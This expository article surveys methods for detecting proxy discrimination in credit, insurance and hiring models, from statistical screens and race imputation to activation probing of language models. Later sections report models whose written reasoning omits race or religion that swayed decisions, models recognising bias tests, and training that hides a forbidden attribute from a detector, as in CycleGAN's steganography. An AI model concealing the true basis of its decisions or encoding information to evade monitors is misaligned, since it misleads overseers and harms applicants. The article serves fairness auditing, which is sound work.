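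Researchers have found such joint proxies in real data. *Equalizing Credit Opportunity in Algorithms* (2022) cites Gillis's finding that the variables in the mortgage disclosure data are collectively "more predictive of race than zip code". A lender that banned ZIP codes but kept those variables would still have the stronger predictor of race.

The joint screen can fail in both directions. If the second model predicts S poorly, that may only mean the model was too simple. Suppose one feature records a coin toss for each person, and another repeats the toss for members of one group and reverses it for everyone else. Neither feature alone is related to S, and a model that only adds the two will find nothing, but comparing them reveals S exactly. Weerts and colleagues advise using the same kind of model for the screen as for the decisions, so that the screen can detect any relationship the deployed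 system could.

AUC is also an average, so the club from the earlier example would barely affect it. One way to avoid this problem is to apply Sharma's test to the second model's estimates as if they were a single feature. In the 25-fact example, the people with 17 or more facts pointing to the group would then form a region that exceeds the 95% threshold. Sharma sketches a similar approach for language models, in which a classifier would estimate group membership from all of a user's text.

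A high AUC does not show that the lender's model uses what its inputs reveal. *Interpretable Classification Models for Recidivism Prediction* (2015) reports that race could be predicted fairly well, though far from perfectly, from the other features, but that adding race hardly improved predictions of reoffending. Race may have had nothing to add, or the other features may already have supplied what it would have added, and the joint screen cannot show which.

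A high AUC also does not show which features to remove. With rich enough data, almost any set of inputs will reveal S. Gillis therefore argues that agencies should stop scrutinising inputs and measure outcomes instead, even in disparate treatment cases.

### Removing or adjusting the features

A firm that finds a proxy usually deletes it, but may want to keep the feature's other information. In Sharma's example, the length of a person's credit history helps predict repayment but can also reveal their age. A lender could cap the length at some number of years, so that the longest histories no longer single out older people.

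Sharma's adjuster generalises this idea. It alters a flagged feature until the feature scores lower on the test, calculating a separate correction for each person and penalising large changes. It needs S during training but not afterwards.

In Californian census data, the category "some other race" made up 12% of everyone but 29% of people without a high school diploma, just enough to flag schooling with B = 3. Deleting schooling reduced the AUC for predicting a high income from 0.896 to 0.887. A gentle adjustment to schooling lowered the group's share of those without a diploma from 29% to 24% and kept 89% of what schooling had contributed to the AUC. A much stronger adjustment lowered the share to 14% and kept 51%. Adding enough random noise to achieve a similar reduction left schooling with no predictive value.

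The adjuster can do better than noise because it can use the information about S in the other features to choose whose values to change. For the synthetic trials, Sharma deliberately included two features that each passed the test alone but were jointly related to S.

*Crowd, Lending, Machine, and Bias* (2020) proposed making every input independent of the forbidden attribute, so that a model could not infer it. But its method adjusts the inputs one by one, which is not enough. In the coin toss example, the two features together reveal S even though each is independent of it.

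Tenev (2024), an economist at a US bank regulator, compared methods that work on the model instead. Tenev added simulated ethnic bias to real mortgage decisions and found that a blind model reproduced it. One method was to include the forbidden attribute in training, then average the model's predictions over the attribute's possible values. In the invented town, this would give everybody a predicted risk of 15%, whereas the blind model predicts 19% in postcode A and 11% in postcode B. Averaging stops postcode from standing in for S, but it makes the predictions less accurate and requires the lender to use S in training, which may be illegal.

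### The coefficient-shift test

Another screen applies Prince and Schwarcz's definition of a proxy by fitting a model with and without S and comparing each feature's weight in the two models. In a regression, a formula that adds up the features' effects, the weight is the coefficient, which is how much the predicted result changes when the feature changes.

In the invented town, adding S to a regression of defaults cuts postcode's coefficient from eight percentage points to zero. In the variant where postcode A itself adds four points of risk, the coefficient falls from 12 points to four.

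In 2023, the Colorado Division of Insurance proposed a version of this test for life insurers. Its *Draft Proposed New Regulation 10-2-xx* would require insurers that use external data, such as credit scores or shopping habits, to estimate each applicant's race. They would then compare approval rates and premiums by estimated race, allowing for factors such as age and tobacco use. According to the law firm Mayer Brown (2023), a statistical difference of 5% or more would lead to a second round of testing, in which the insurer would fit one model without race and another with it. If the coefficient of any external variable differed between the two models, the regulator would deem that variable unfairly discriminatory.

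Taken literally, the draft rule's test is extremely strict, because it sets no minimum change and coefficients nearly always move a little when a correlated variable is added to a model. Colorado had still not adopted the rule in October 2025, when its Division of Insurance reissued *Revised Bulletin No. B-10.004* (2025). According to ResourcePro's *Colorado Amended Bulletin B-10.004*, a later version excuses life, car and health insurers from describing such tests in their annual reports until the state adopts a rule.

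Another problem with the draft, which could make it too lenient, is that it applies the test to the insurer's own decisions rather than to what later happened to the customers. Suppose the lender in the invented town sets interest rates in proportion to the blind model's predictions, 19% and 11%. Postcode then explains the rates completely, so adding S to the formula changes nothing. The analyst finds no proxy, even though the same test on defaults found a perfect one in the same town. When the test is applied to prices, the coefficient shifts only if the analyst's formula omits or misdescribes something that affects the price and is related to S.

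Huang and Hooker (2026), in *Fairness Testing for Algorithmic Pricing*, applied the test to prices from 34 car insurers in Illinois. The data were each insurer's quotes across 923 ZIP codes for the same imaginary customer, a 30-year-old schoolteacher with a clean record and a 2016 Toyota Camry. The possible proxy was the state's figure for insurance losses in each ZIP code. In place of S, they marked the 104 ZIP codes where at least half of residents were not white.

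Their main finding is that the usual formula overstates the uncertainty in the difference between the two coefficients. It adds up the coefficients' uncertainties as if they came from separate samples. But both coefficients come from the same quotes and tend to err in the same direction, so an analyst can estimate the difference much more precisely than either one. Huang and Hooker's correction reduced the standard error by 92% on average. At Farmers Automobile, for example, the coefficient shifted by 22%, which was 1.1 standard errors under the usual formula and 12.6 under the corrected one.

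| Result for the 34 insurers | Number |
|---|---|
| Shift statistically significant under the usual formula | 0 |
| Shift statistically significant under the corrected formula | 34 |
| Shift also larger than 10% | 16 |

The count of 16 depends on the researchers' choice of a 10% cut-off, which includes an insurer with a shift of 10.2% but excludes one with 9.3%. In a separate comparison, all 34 insurers charged $34 to $158 a year more in mostly minority ZIP codes than in white ones with similar losses.

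It is less clear that the loss figure was acting as a proxy for race. The formula in that price comparison included a marker for Chicago but left out the insurers' own territories and pricing tiers, and on average it explained less than half of the variation in premiums. The shifts therefore suggest that something outside the formula raises prices in minority areas, but they do not identify it. The loss figures were also several years older than the quotes, and the industry disputes that they reflect each insurer's risk. Huang and Hooker offer the data as an illustration of their method, not as a finding against any insurer.

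### Guessing race from name and address

Nearly all of these tests need S for each person, and outside mortgage lending, US lenders and their regulators generally have to estimate race. The most common method is Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG). It starts from the share of people with a given surname who belong to each race, then adjusts for where the person lives:

P(race | surname, place) = P(race | surname) · P(place | race) / (the same product, added up over all races)

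Suppose, to simplify, that there are only two races, and that 40% of people with a certain surname are Black and 60% are white. Someone with this surname lives in a neighbourhood that is home to three in every 100,000 Black people and one in every 100,000 white people. The probability that the person is Black is then (0.4 × 3) / (0.4 × 3 + 0.6 × 1), or 67%. A newer version, BIFSG, also uses first names. If the person's first name is twice as common among Black people as among white people, the probability rises to 80%. Both versions assume that, within each race, people's names are unrelated to where they live. This assumption fails when relatives share a surname and live near one another.

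Federal agencies used these estimates of race in a series of cases about car loans. In the first, Ally Bank agreed in 2013 to pay $80 million to borrowers. Critics questioned whether guesses about race could support such penalties.

Xin, Hooker and Huang (2026), in *How Proxy Race Distorts Regression-Based Fairness Audits*, assigned each of 1.85 million North Carolina voters their most likely race according to BIFSG, then compared these labels with the race the voters had reported when they registered. By their counts, 81% of the labels were correct. But the method labelled 32% of Black voters as white, and 22% of the people it labelled Black were white.

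The researchers then assigned each voter the average car insurance premium for their ZIP code, age and gender. The table shows how many dollars more per month each group paid than white voters.

| Group | Using reported race | Expected if wrong labels only mixed the groups | Using imputed race |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asian | 2.04 | 1.68 | 1.77 |
| Black | 2.66 | 1.71 | 3.42 |
| Hispanic | 3.55 | 2.52 | 3.32 |
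| Other | 2.53 | 1.33 | 2.93 |

The middle column shows why imputed race can hide a disparity. The people labelled Black include 82,036 white voters, who bring that group's average down to $2.08 above the true white average. The people labelled white include 140,072 Black voters, who help to raise that group's average by $0.37. The gap between the two labelled groups is therefore $1.71 instead of $2.66. The gap shrinks even if the mistakes are otherwise random, and it shrinks most for small groups living among a large majority.

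But the mistakes are not random, because BIFSG relies partly on addresses and so tends to give people the race of their neighbours. A Black person in a mostly white ZIP code, for example, is more likely to be labelled white. The imputed race therefore partly reflects the neighbourhood, which also affects premiums. For Black voters, this more than cancelled out the effect of the mixing, and the measured gap grew to $3.42. After the researchers adjusted for age, gender, and local income, poverty and unemployment, the measured gap was still too large, at $2.27 instead of $1.74.

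In this dataset, race can affect premiums only through ZIP code, age and gender, which probably makes the exaggeration larger than it would be if prices also reflected each driver's record. All the gaps in the table are real, so the study demonstrates only exaggeration. The same mechanism could produce a false gap if prices varied by neighbourhood but the true racial averages were equal.

Imputed race also weakens Sharma's test. Suppose the estimates give every member of a group a 90% chance of belonging to it and every non-member a 10% chance, and that the group is half the population. In a region where 95% of people are members, the estimated share is only 86%, so the feature passes when it should fail. Sharma corrects for this by lowering the threshold to 86%. The correction requires a sample of people whose race the tester knows, and errors in the estimates must be unrelated to the feature.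 ZIP code, the feature investigators have most reason to suspect, cannot meet the second condition because the estimates are partly based on it, so the corrected test cannot be used reliably on it.

*Principled Frequentist Estimation of Racial Disparity in Credit Approval under Unobserved Race* (2025) discusses another correction, BIRDiE, which uses surnames to separate the effect of race from that of place. It assumes that once race and the other predictors are known, a person's surname has no further connection with the decision. A lender whose system uses surnames, or something derived from them such as an email address, would violate that assumption. Xin and colleagues also point to a solution that avoids guessing race, in which a trusted third party could hold the race that customers report and run the tests, so that the insurer never sees it.

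## Testing whether the model uses what the inputs reveal

A model may not use what its inputs reveal about S. To check whether it does, testers can compare its decisions across groups, change an application and see whether the decision changes, or look inside the model for a part that tracks S.

### Gaps in decisions and in errors

The demographic parity gap is the difference between two groups' rates of favourable decisions:

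P(D = 1 | S = 0) − P(D = 1 | S = 1)

The four-fifths rule compares the same two rates as a ratio. In the invented town, the lender that refuses anyone with a predicted risk above 15% has a gap of 80 percentage points. But even a lender that could foresee every default would have a gap, because it would approve 90% of the safer group and 80% of the riskier one.

Error measures compare people whose outcomes are the same. The equal opportunity gap, for example, is the difference in approval rates among people who would repay (Y = 0):

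P(D = 1 | Y = 0, S = 0) − P(D = 1 | Y = 0, S = 1)

The perfect lender has no gap on this measure. The lender that decides by postcode still has a gap of 80 points, because within each group people repay at the same rate in both postcodes. Equalised odds, a stricter standard that Hardt and colleagues proposed in 2016, also requires equal approval rates among people who would default.

A lender rarely learns whether the people it refused would have repaid, so it can usually only estimate these gaps. The recorded outcomes may also be biased. Yeom, Datta and Fredrikson (2018) point out in *Hunting for Discriminatory Proxies in Linear Regression Models* that a model with equal error rates can perpetuate past discrimination if that discrimination affected the outcomes it learned from.

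### What a group average hides

Yeom and colleagues imagine a policing model that overstates the risk posed by people of one race. Someone could "repair" it by lowering the scores of a few members of that race until the average scores for the two races match. Everyone else of that race would still get the same inflated scores.

An average can also hide a rule that decides every case by race and sex. Suppose a lender has equal numbers of female and male applicants from each of two racial groups, and approves only the women from group 1 and the men from group 2.

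| Approval rate | Women | Men | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group 1 | 100% | 0% | 50% |
| Group 2 | 0% | 100% | 50% |
| Everyone | 50% | 50% | 50% |

The parity gap is zero between the groups and between the sexes. If people in all four cells are equally likely to repay, the error rates match too. Computer scientists call this fairness gerrymandering, after the practice of drawing electoral boundaries to favour one party.

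Testers can address this by also checking combinations of attributes, but the computation required grows quickly with the number of attributes. With ten yes-or-no attributes, a tester can define 59,048 subgroups by requiring a yes, requiring a no or ignoring each attribute. With 20 attributes, there are about 3.5 billion. Many subgroups will contain only a few people, so their approval rates will vary a lot by chance. *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering* (2017) therefore multiplies each subgroup's share of the population by the difference between its approval rate and the overall rate. Each cell in the table scores 0.25 × 0.50 = 0.125. But under this measure, a lender could refuse everyone in a very small subgroup and still get a low score.

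The same work proved that finding a mistreated subgroup is about as hard as the standard learning problem of predicting the lender's decisions from the protected attributes at least slightly better than a constant guess. In the example, guessing "approved" for the women of group 1 and "refused" for everyone else is right 75% of the time, against 50% for a constant guess. No known algorithm solves this problem efficiently in every case. According to *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026), ordinary machine-learning methods make it manageable in practice. Even when these methods find nothing, a mistreated subgroup may still exist.

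These methods can also help build a fairer model. An auditing algorithm repeatedly looks for the worst-treated subgroup while a learning algorithm adjusts the model in response. This protects only the kinds of subgroup that the auditing algorithm can search for.

### Changing one fact at a time

Even a large gap does not show which inputs produced it. A paired-input test uses the same method as human testers, giving the model two applications that differ in only one fact. Software lets the tester repeat this thousands of times.

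Changing a person's race in the input will not expose a model that relies on proxies. A blind model has no race field, and a model that has one but works from postcodes will give the same answer whatever the field contains. The tester would have to change the postcode instead.

Barach (2026), in *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring*, turns this into a test of individual decisions. The auditor lists the protected attributes and their close proxies, sets them all to values typical of the favoured group, and runs the application again. If the decision changes, the auditor flags it for review. This needs only two queries per application, but it misses any proxy that the auditor failed to list. Barach reports an AUC of 0.963 for finding biased decisions in the Adult data. However, Barach counts a decision as biased if it changes under the same procedure, so the figure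 doesn't show that the list was complete. Correcting the flagged decisions narrowed the disparities without eliminating them, because features that Barach classed as merit, such as education, also carried information about the protected attributes.

It is also unclear which facts should stay the same. If an applicant had belonged to the other group, they might have lived elsewhere, attended a different school and earned a different income. Kusner and colleagues proposed a standard called counterfactual fairness, under which a person should get the same decision they would have received if their protected attribute had been different. To apply it, an analyst needs a causal model, usually drawn as a diagram with arrows from causes to effects.

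Suppose the diagram for the invented town has an arrow from group to postcode. If members of the riskier group had belonged to the other group, 90% of them would have lived in postcode B, and their average predicted risk would have been 11.8% instead of 18.2%. Without that arrow, their postcodes and predicted risks would have stayed the same. Both diagrams fit the town's data equally well, so analysts who disagree about what makes postcode a proxy may also disagree about the diagram.

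### A part of the model that tracks S and affects the answer

*Proxy Discrimination in Data-Driven Systems* (Datta, Fredrikson and colleagues, 2017) examines the model's calculations, so it doesn't need a causal diagram. It defines a model as using a proxy if some part of the model is both strongly associated with S and influential on the model's output.

To measure association, they take the part's result P and calculate

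d(P, S) = 1 − [H(P | S) + H(S | P)] / H(P, S)

H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty in bits. H(P | S) is the uncertainty about P that remains once we know S, H(S | P) is the reverse, and H(P, S) is the uncertainty about the two together. The score is 0 if P and S are unrelated and 1 if each determines the other. To measure influence, the tester replaces P for one person with its value for another person chosen at random, keeps the rest of the calculation the same, and finds how often the decision changes. The tester chooses two thresholds, ε and δ, and the model has proxy use if some part of it has an association of at least ε and an influence of at least δ.

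Their main example is a bank that knows each applicant's ZIP code and level of interest in a loan. Suppose there are four equally large ZIP codes, two entirely white and two entirely Black, and half the people of each race are keen to borrow.

| The bank lends to | Association of its ZIP code check with race | Influence of the check | Gap in approval rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone in the two white ZIP codes | 1 | 0.5 | 100 points |
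| Everyone in one white and one Black ZIP code | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Keen applicants in white ZIP codes and reluctant ones in Black ZIP codes | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |

The last bank is masking its use of race. It makes as many offers to Black applicants as to white ones, but chooses the Black applicants least likely to accept. Comparing approval rates by race shows no difference, just as in the four-cell example. A subgroup audit would find the pattern only if the auditor thought to split applicants by interest. Datta and colleagues' method finds it in the ZIP code check.

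The measure of association accounts for how well the input and race each predict the other, so that it does not flag every informative input as a proxy. The full ZIP code reveals race exactly, but race only narrows the ZIP code down to two possibilities, so their association is 0.5. Only the part of this information that the model extracts matters, and the second bank in the table extracts no information about race.

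To detect proxy use, an algorithm calculates both measures for every expression in the model's code, using a sample of records that includes S. It reports the expressions that exceed both thresholds, and a person decides whether each use is justified. Datta and colleagues tried this on a decision tree, a series of yes-or-no checks, trained on the Adult data without gender. The first check in the tree used relationship status, which includes the categories "husband" and "wife". Another algorithm repaired the tree by replacing a check on education with a constant. The relationship check stayed in the tree but had much less influence.

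The result depends on how the program is written. The masking bank could replace its check for the two white ZIP codes with a chain of checks on one ZIP code at a time. Each check would have an association of only 0.21 with race, though the bank's decisions would stay the same. This kind of problem is hard to avoid. Datta and colleagues proved that no definition based only on a model's inputs and outputs can meet four conditions that all seem reasonable. One condition is that replacing an input with a formula that predicts it perfectly should not change the verdict. They do not claim that their method works on programs written to evade it.

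### Proxies spread across a formula

A proxy may also be spread over many terms of a formula. Yeom and colleagues extended the method to linear regression, which predicts by adding up terms, each an input multiplied by its weight. A part can include any fraction of each term, from none to all. Association is the squared correlation between the part and S, and influence is the part's variance divided by the prediction's variance.

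For example, let G be 1 for members of the protected group and −1 for everyone else, with the two groups equal in size. Let U be an unrelated quantity with the same variance as G. A score has two terms, which equal G + 4U and G − U.

| Part of the score | Equals | Association | Influence |
|---|---|---|---|
| First term | G + 4U | 0.06 | 1.31 |
| Second term | G − U | 0.50 | 0.15 |
| Whole score | 2G + 3U | 0.31 | 1.00 |
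| A quarter of the first term plus the second | 1.25G | 1.00 | 0.12 |

With thresholds of 0.6 for association and 0.1 for influence, neither term is a proxy, nor is the whole score. But combining a quarter of the first term with the second cancels U and leaves only group membership. The first term's influence exceeds 1 because the second term offsets some of its variation.

Trying every mixture would take too long, so Yeom and colleagues treat the search as an optimisation problem. Their fast version overestimates influence, so it can raise false alarms, but if it finds no proxy, none exists above the thresholds.

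Yeom and colleagues tested their search on a regression that predicted violent crime rates in 1,994 American communities from 90 variables, none of which measured race directly. For S, they used the difference between the percentages of Black and white residents. The strongest association between any single input and S was 0.73, but a mixture of 58 inputs reached 0.85, with an influence of 0.34. They also built an imitation of the model that Chicago's police used to score people's risk of being involved in a shooting, since they had no access to the original. The imitation contained only weak proxies for race, and much of their strength came from a variable for gang membership. Users can exempt one such variable if there is a good reason to use it, but the search still flags mixtures that track S much more closely than the exempt variable does.

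These methods suit models with readable parts. A large language model learns from vast amounts of text and can read a résumé and answer in words. It computes its answer with billions of learned numbers and has no short list of expressions to check. Researchers have therefore mostly returned to testing these models with paired inputs. More recently, they have also looked for patterns of activity inside the model that are associated with S and influence its output.

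### Names on applications

In most paired tests of language models, researchers change the applicant's name. Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, gave 14 models 24,024 pairs of fictitious applicants for real entry-level jobs. The two applicants in each pair had the same education and work history, but one had a name typical of Black Americans and the other one typical of white Americans. The model had to answer yes or no to offering a phone interview.

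GPT-3.5-turbo, released in 2023, accepted only the white-named applicant in 953 pairs and only the Black-named one in 443. The difference is 2.1% of all pairs, somewhat more than the gap of 1.6 percentage points in a large field experiment with American employers. None of the 13 newer models significantly favoured white names. Nine favoured Black names by 0.4 to 3.0 points, though two of these results would no longer be statistically significant after correcting for the number of models tested. GPT-5.4-mini, from March 2026, showed no clear gap by race or sex.

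Every model in that study got the same short instructions. Karvonen and Marks (2025) found in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* that longer, more realistic instructions can change the result. With simple prompts that warned against discrimination, four models with downloadable weights had racial gaps below two points. The researchers then added a company's name, its location and a description of its culture from its careers page. One model's gap rose to 11 points, in favour of Black candidates. Three leading commercial models of the time developed gaps of six to nine points in the same direction. Asking the models to reason before answering removed those gaps, but telling them to accept only the top 10% of candidates brought the gaps back.

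Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, tested five newer models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5, with 40,726 requests about hiring, lending and medical triage. The models rated applicants, accepted or rejected them, or ranked them in groups of four. None of the 36 planned comparisons between racial groups was significant after correction for multiple comparisons. The hiring data were precise enough to rule out a ranking penalty for Black names as large as the one an earlier study had found for another group in charity decisions. The lending and triage estimates were too imprecise to rule out a penalty of that size. The prompts were short and gave no company details, so the study does not show whether these models would show gaps between groups in the settings that Karvonen and Marks used.

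The design of a test can affect the rankings as much as the candidates' names do. Vohra and Ravikiran found that being listed first raised a candidate by 0.11 places, an effect at least comparable to that of race. When they submitted the same application under four names, the models always ranked all four equally. When asked afterwards what the request was for, the models called it a test of fairness or bias 89% of the time. They also gave equal ranks when the four applications differed only in a hobby or neighbourhood, so the equal ranks may not mean that they were hiding a preference. The researchers therefore based their ranking results on disguised tests, in which the applicants also differed in quality. The models mentioned unprompted that these were tests of bias only 2% of the time.

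Most of this evidence concerns American names. *Can AI Judge You?* (2026) describes mixed results for caste in India. One study found that models shortlisted dominant-caste names more often, while another found that changing the names in interview transcripts had no significant effect.

### Dialect and other indirect cues

A model may treat a name differently from other cues to the same attribute. In *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation*, Törnberg (2026) asked 19 models yes-or-no questions about short texts. In one experiment, the texts differed only in a person's name. In the other, they had the same content but differed in dialect, using either Standard American English or African American Vernacular English.

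| Question | Black name compared with white name | African American dialect compared with standard English |
|---|---|---|
| Is this person hireable? | 3.1 points more often yes | 30.5 points less often yes |
| Is this person self-disciplined? | 6.0 points less often yes | 14.8 points less often yes |

All 19 models rated people with Black names as more hireable on average, and all 19 rated people who wrote in the dialect as less hireable. An auditor who tested only names and hiring could have concluded that the models had no bias against Black applicants. Törnberg suspects that developers have mainly corrected the bias that auditors test for most often. The results fit this explanation, but the study did not examine how developers trained the models. It also used only 15 pairs of self-introductions for the hiring question. An employer might also argue that some jobs require standard written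 English.

*From a River in Gilead to the Inference Distributions* (2026) describes a 2024 experiment in which models associated more negative adjectives with text in the dialect than with standard English text of the same meaning. The same models expressed more favourable stereotypes when the researchers named the race. Naming the dialect may instead increase bias. In *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models* (2026), models made more biased judgements when told which dialect a tweet was in.

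Karvonen and Marks tested a cue that remains after names are removed, the applicant's college. They took anonymous résumés and added a line saying that the applicant belonged to a particular college's alumni technology network. Models favoured applicants from Howard and Morehouse, two historically Black colleges, over those from Georgetown and Emory, which are mostly white. The colleges also differ in other ways, so this result alone does not prove that the models were responding to race.

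In all these studies, the researchers had to choose which cue to test. *Biases in the Blind Spot* (Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues, 2026) automates that choice. One language model reads a sample of applications and suggests facts that might affect the decision. Software then produces two versions of each application, one that emphasises the fact and one that plays it down, and submits both to the model under test. A statistical test corrects for the number of facts tried. To check the method, the researchers secretly instructed a model to favour or penalise particular facts, and the method found 34 of the 40 planted biases.

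They applied it to seven models in hiring, lending and university admissions. One model, QwQ-32B, accepted candidates four percentage points more often when they spoke Spanish, although the job did not require it. Two others approved loans 3.5 and 4.8 points more often when the applicant seemed proficient in English. Either language skill could be a proxy for national origin. However, the method only tests facts that a language model suggests. It would probably miss a combination of many weak clues that has no name, like the 25 facts in the previous section.

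### The reasons a model gives

Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer, but this reasoning can omit a forbidden attribute that affected the decision. Karvonen and Marks studied 63 résumés for which Claude 4 Sonnet's decision changed with the applicant's apparent race or sex. The model's reasoning never mentioned either as a factor.

Arcuschin and colleagues found the same kind of omission in lending. Claude Sonnet 4 approved applicants from minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often than otherwise identical applicants from the majority religion. In one pair, the model described the same debt-to-income ratio as a decisive problem for one applicant but as outweighed by strengths elsewhere in the application for the second. It cited religion in only 12.4% of the responses where the decision changed.

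Some models mention such attributes much more often than others. GPT-4.1 mentioned one race-related factor in 6% of responses, while Grok 4.1 Fast mentioned it in 67.5%. But a mention does not show that the factor affected the decision, since Grok sometimes noted an applicant's background and called it irrelevant to the loan. A model can also use a factor without mentioning it. Arcuschin and colleagues' check for mentions can also miss reasoning that cites a proxy, such as an activity associated with one group, instead of the group itself.

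### Looking inside the model

Researchers can look for S in a model's activations, the numbers it computes while it processes a text. A simple method is to average the activations for many texts with Black-associated names, do the same for many texts with white-associated names, and subtract one average from the other. The difference gives a direction along which the two kinds of text tend to separate. This separation shows that the activations are associated with S, but not that the model uses S to make decisions. To measure that influence, researchers change the activations along that direction and see whether the decisions change.

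Karvonen and Marks used such directions to remove bias. If v is an activation, u is a direction of length one for race, and b is the midpoint between the two groups' averages along u, the edited activation is

v′ = v − (v · u − b)u

Suppose texts with Black-associated names average −3 along the direction and texts with white-associated names average 5. The edit sets every text to the midpoint, 1, and leaves the rest of the activation unchanged. Karvonen and Marks applied a version of this edit, for race and for sex, at every layer of four models. The remaining gaps in interview rates were usually below one percentage point and always below 2.5. Scores on a general knowledge test fell by 0.1 to 3.7 points, depending on the model.

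The researchers found the directions using artificial scenarios that signalled race by name, but the edit also reduced the bias from college affiliations. This is good evidence that the models were using the colleges at least partly as a sign of race. It nearly meets Datta and colleagues' definition, because they found something inside the models that tracks race and showed that it affects the decision.

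Such directions do not always transfer between tasks. Nguyen and Tan (2025), in *On the Effectiveness and Generalization of Race Representations for Debiasing High-Stakes Decisions*, located race in a Gemma model's activations during university admissions decisions. Editing the same part of the activations during hiring decisions reduced their measure of bias from 7.28 to 2.67. With a LLaMA 3.2 model, the transfer largely failed. They concluded that models represent race differently in different tasks. An auditor who finds nothing with a direction from one task may therefore need to search for a new direction in the task being audited.

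A model's internal representations can also differ between groups in relevant ways that its answers do not show. *Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?* (2026) measured how models represent a user's expertise. These representations sometimes differed by demographic group even when tests of the models' answers found no gap, and changing the representations altered hiring rates. In *Fair outputs, Biased Internals* (2026), models made equal mortgage decisions for applicants with Black-associated and white-associated names. When the researchers shifted the activations for white-associated names towards those for Black-associated names, the decisions changed. The reverse shift had much less effect.

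Whether such a model uses race is harder to determine. Datta and colleagues measured a part's influence by substituting values that the part takes for real people. An artificial push, by contrast, can move activations further than any real application would, so it can change a decision that race never affects in normal use. Karvonen and Marks used a more convincing test: they edited out a direction and found that an existing gap shrank. But that test requires a gap to begin with, and a direction captures only information that a linear formula can read.

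Still, a hidden difference may matter when conditions change. In *Fair outputs, Biased Internals*, a second language model repeatedly adjusted the mortgage model's instructions until the mortgage model discriminated significantly against applicants with Black-associated names. The second model could do this without explicitly asking for biased decisions, so someone reading the instructions might have found nothing wrong.

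## How training against a test can hide information from it

A developer who finds the forbidden attribute S inside a model will usually want to remove it. One way is to keep training the model while a detector looks for S, and to add a penalty whenever the detector succeeds:

total loss = task error + λ · (how well the detector reads S)

Training lowers this total through many small adjustments, and λ sets the weight of the detector's penalty. Removing S lowers the penalty, but so does encoding S in a form that the detector misses. The formula does not distinguish between these changes, so training can hide S even if nobody intends it to.

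Suppose a model represents each loan applicant with one number, 2 for members of the group and 1 for everyone else, and its later steps use that number to predict default. The detector compares the two groups' average numbers, and training penalizes any difference. Giving everyone the same number would remove the penalty but make the predictions worse. The model could instead put a minus sign in front of the number for half of each group, chosen by something irrelevant such as whether the application number is even. Both averages would then be zero, which would also remove the penalty. The later steps could still recover group membership by ignoring the sign, so the predictions would be as good as before and the total loss would be lower than if everyone had the same number.

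### Details that survived in a map

Chu, Zhmoginov and Sandler (2017) gave an early demonstration in *CycleGAN, a Master of Steganography*. They trained two image translators together on about 1,000 aerial photographs and 1,000 maps, one to turn photographs into maps and the other to turn maps back into photographs. Training rewarded the translators for producing images that a detector could not tell from real ones, and for recovering the original photograph after it had been turned into a map and back.

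These goals conflict because a map leaves out most of what a photograph shows. Many photographs with different trees and roof colours correspond to the same map, so nobody could reconstruct the right one from an ordinary map. Yet the reconstructions were nearly identical to the originals. In one photograph, a white roof had a pattern of black dots. The map showed the roof as plain grey, but the dots reappeared in the reconstruction.

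When Chu and colleagues increased the contrast of the generated maps, they found a fine pattern in areas that had looked plain. Random noise of about three brightness levels out of 256, too little for a person to notice, almost completely spoiled the reconstruction, and ordinary JPEG compression also destroyed it. The second translator became more sensitive to these faint patterns as training went on, so training had in effect produced a code shared by the two translators, although neither training goal required one.

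Chu and colleagues suggested giving the map an extra channel to carry the missing details openly. *StegoGAN* (2024) does something similar inside the network and also adds noise, because a little noise usually destroys the hidden signal. An open channel removes the reason to hide information, but it helps only if the overseer doesn't mind the information being there. For forbidden attributes, Tenev's method of including the attribute in training and averaging it out afterwards is a partial equivalent.

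### An adversary that could no longer read race

In *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data*, Elazar and Goldberg (2018) studied a detector that learns alongside the model. Their model had an encoder, which turned each tweet into a list of numbers, and a classifier, which used those numbers to predict whether the tweet had contained a positive or a negative emoji. The detector, a second classifier called the adversary, was trained to predict the author's race from the same numbers, while the encoder was trained to make the adversary fail. The data contained equal numbers of tweets from Black and white authors, so random guessing would be right half the time.

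After 50 passes through the data, the adversary was right 49.0% of the time, which suggested that the encoder had removed all information about race. The researchers then froze the encoder and trained a new classifier on its output, using the same design as the adversary and the same tweets. The new classifier was right 56.0% of the time. On 166,000 tweets not used in the adversarial training, a new classifier was right 59.7% of the time.

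They repeated the experiment with gender and age, and with the task of predicting whether a tweet mentioned another user. The adversary's accuracy ended up close to 50% each time.

| Main task | Attribute | Fresh classifier, model trained without an adversary | Fresh classifier, model trained with one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emoji | Race | 64.5% | 56.0% |
| Mentions | Race | 71.5% | 63.1% |
| Mentions | Gender | 60.1% | 58.5% |
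| Mentions | Age | 59.4% | 57.3% |

Adversarial training therefore removed some of the information, but much less than one would conclude from the adversary's score. A likely reason is that the adversary is trained against an encoder that keeps changing to defeat it, whereas a fresh classifier is trained on a fixed one. Using five adversaries at once lowered the first figure only from 56.0% to 54.8%, and with ten the model could not learn its main task.

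The encoder may not have moved the information somewhere new. The tweets that consistently revealed their writers' race contained rarer words than the others, and Elazar and Goldberg suspected that these words had appeared too rarely in training for the encoder to lose their connection with race. If so, some of the information had stayed where it was, but the adversary's score was misleading either way.

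Part of the result did not hold up on other data. *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes Revisited* (Barrett, Kementchedjhieva and colleagues, 2019), a follow-up that Elazar co-wrote, tested the age and gender classifiers on tweets from other collections and on blogs, hotel reviews and social media posts. Accuracy fell to around 50% in nearly every case, even for the model trained without an adversary, apparently because the classifiers had learned quirks of the original sample. The paper did not retest race, where the original evidence was stronger.

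An auditor should therefore train a new detector after the model is finished, and test it on data from a different source. The developer must also keep the detector's results out of later training, because adjusting the model until every new detector fails makes those detectors part of the training too.

### Erasure with a guarantee

Another defence is to remove S by a calculation that provably prevents every detector of a given kind from recovering it. *LEACE* (2023) does this for linear predictors, which only add up weighted inputs. It makes the smallest edit to the model's internal numbers that gives both groups exactly the same average on each of them. The edit that Karvonen and Marks used on hiring models works on the same principle.

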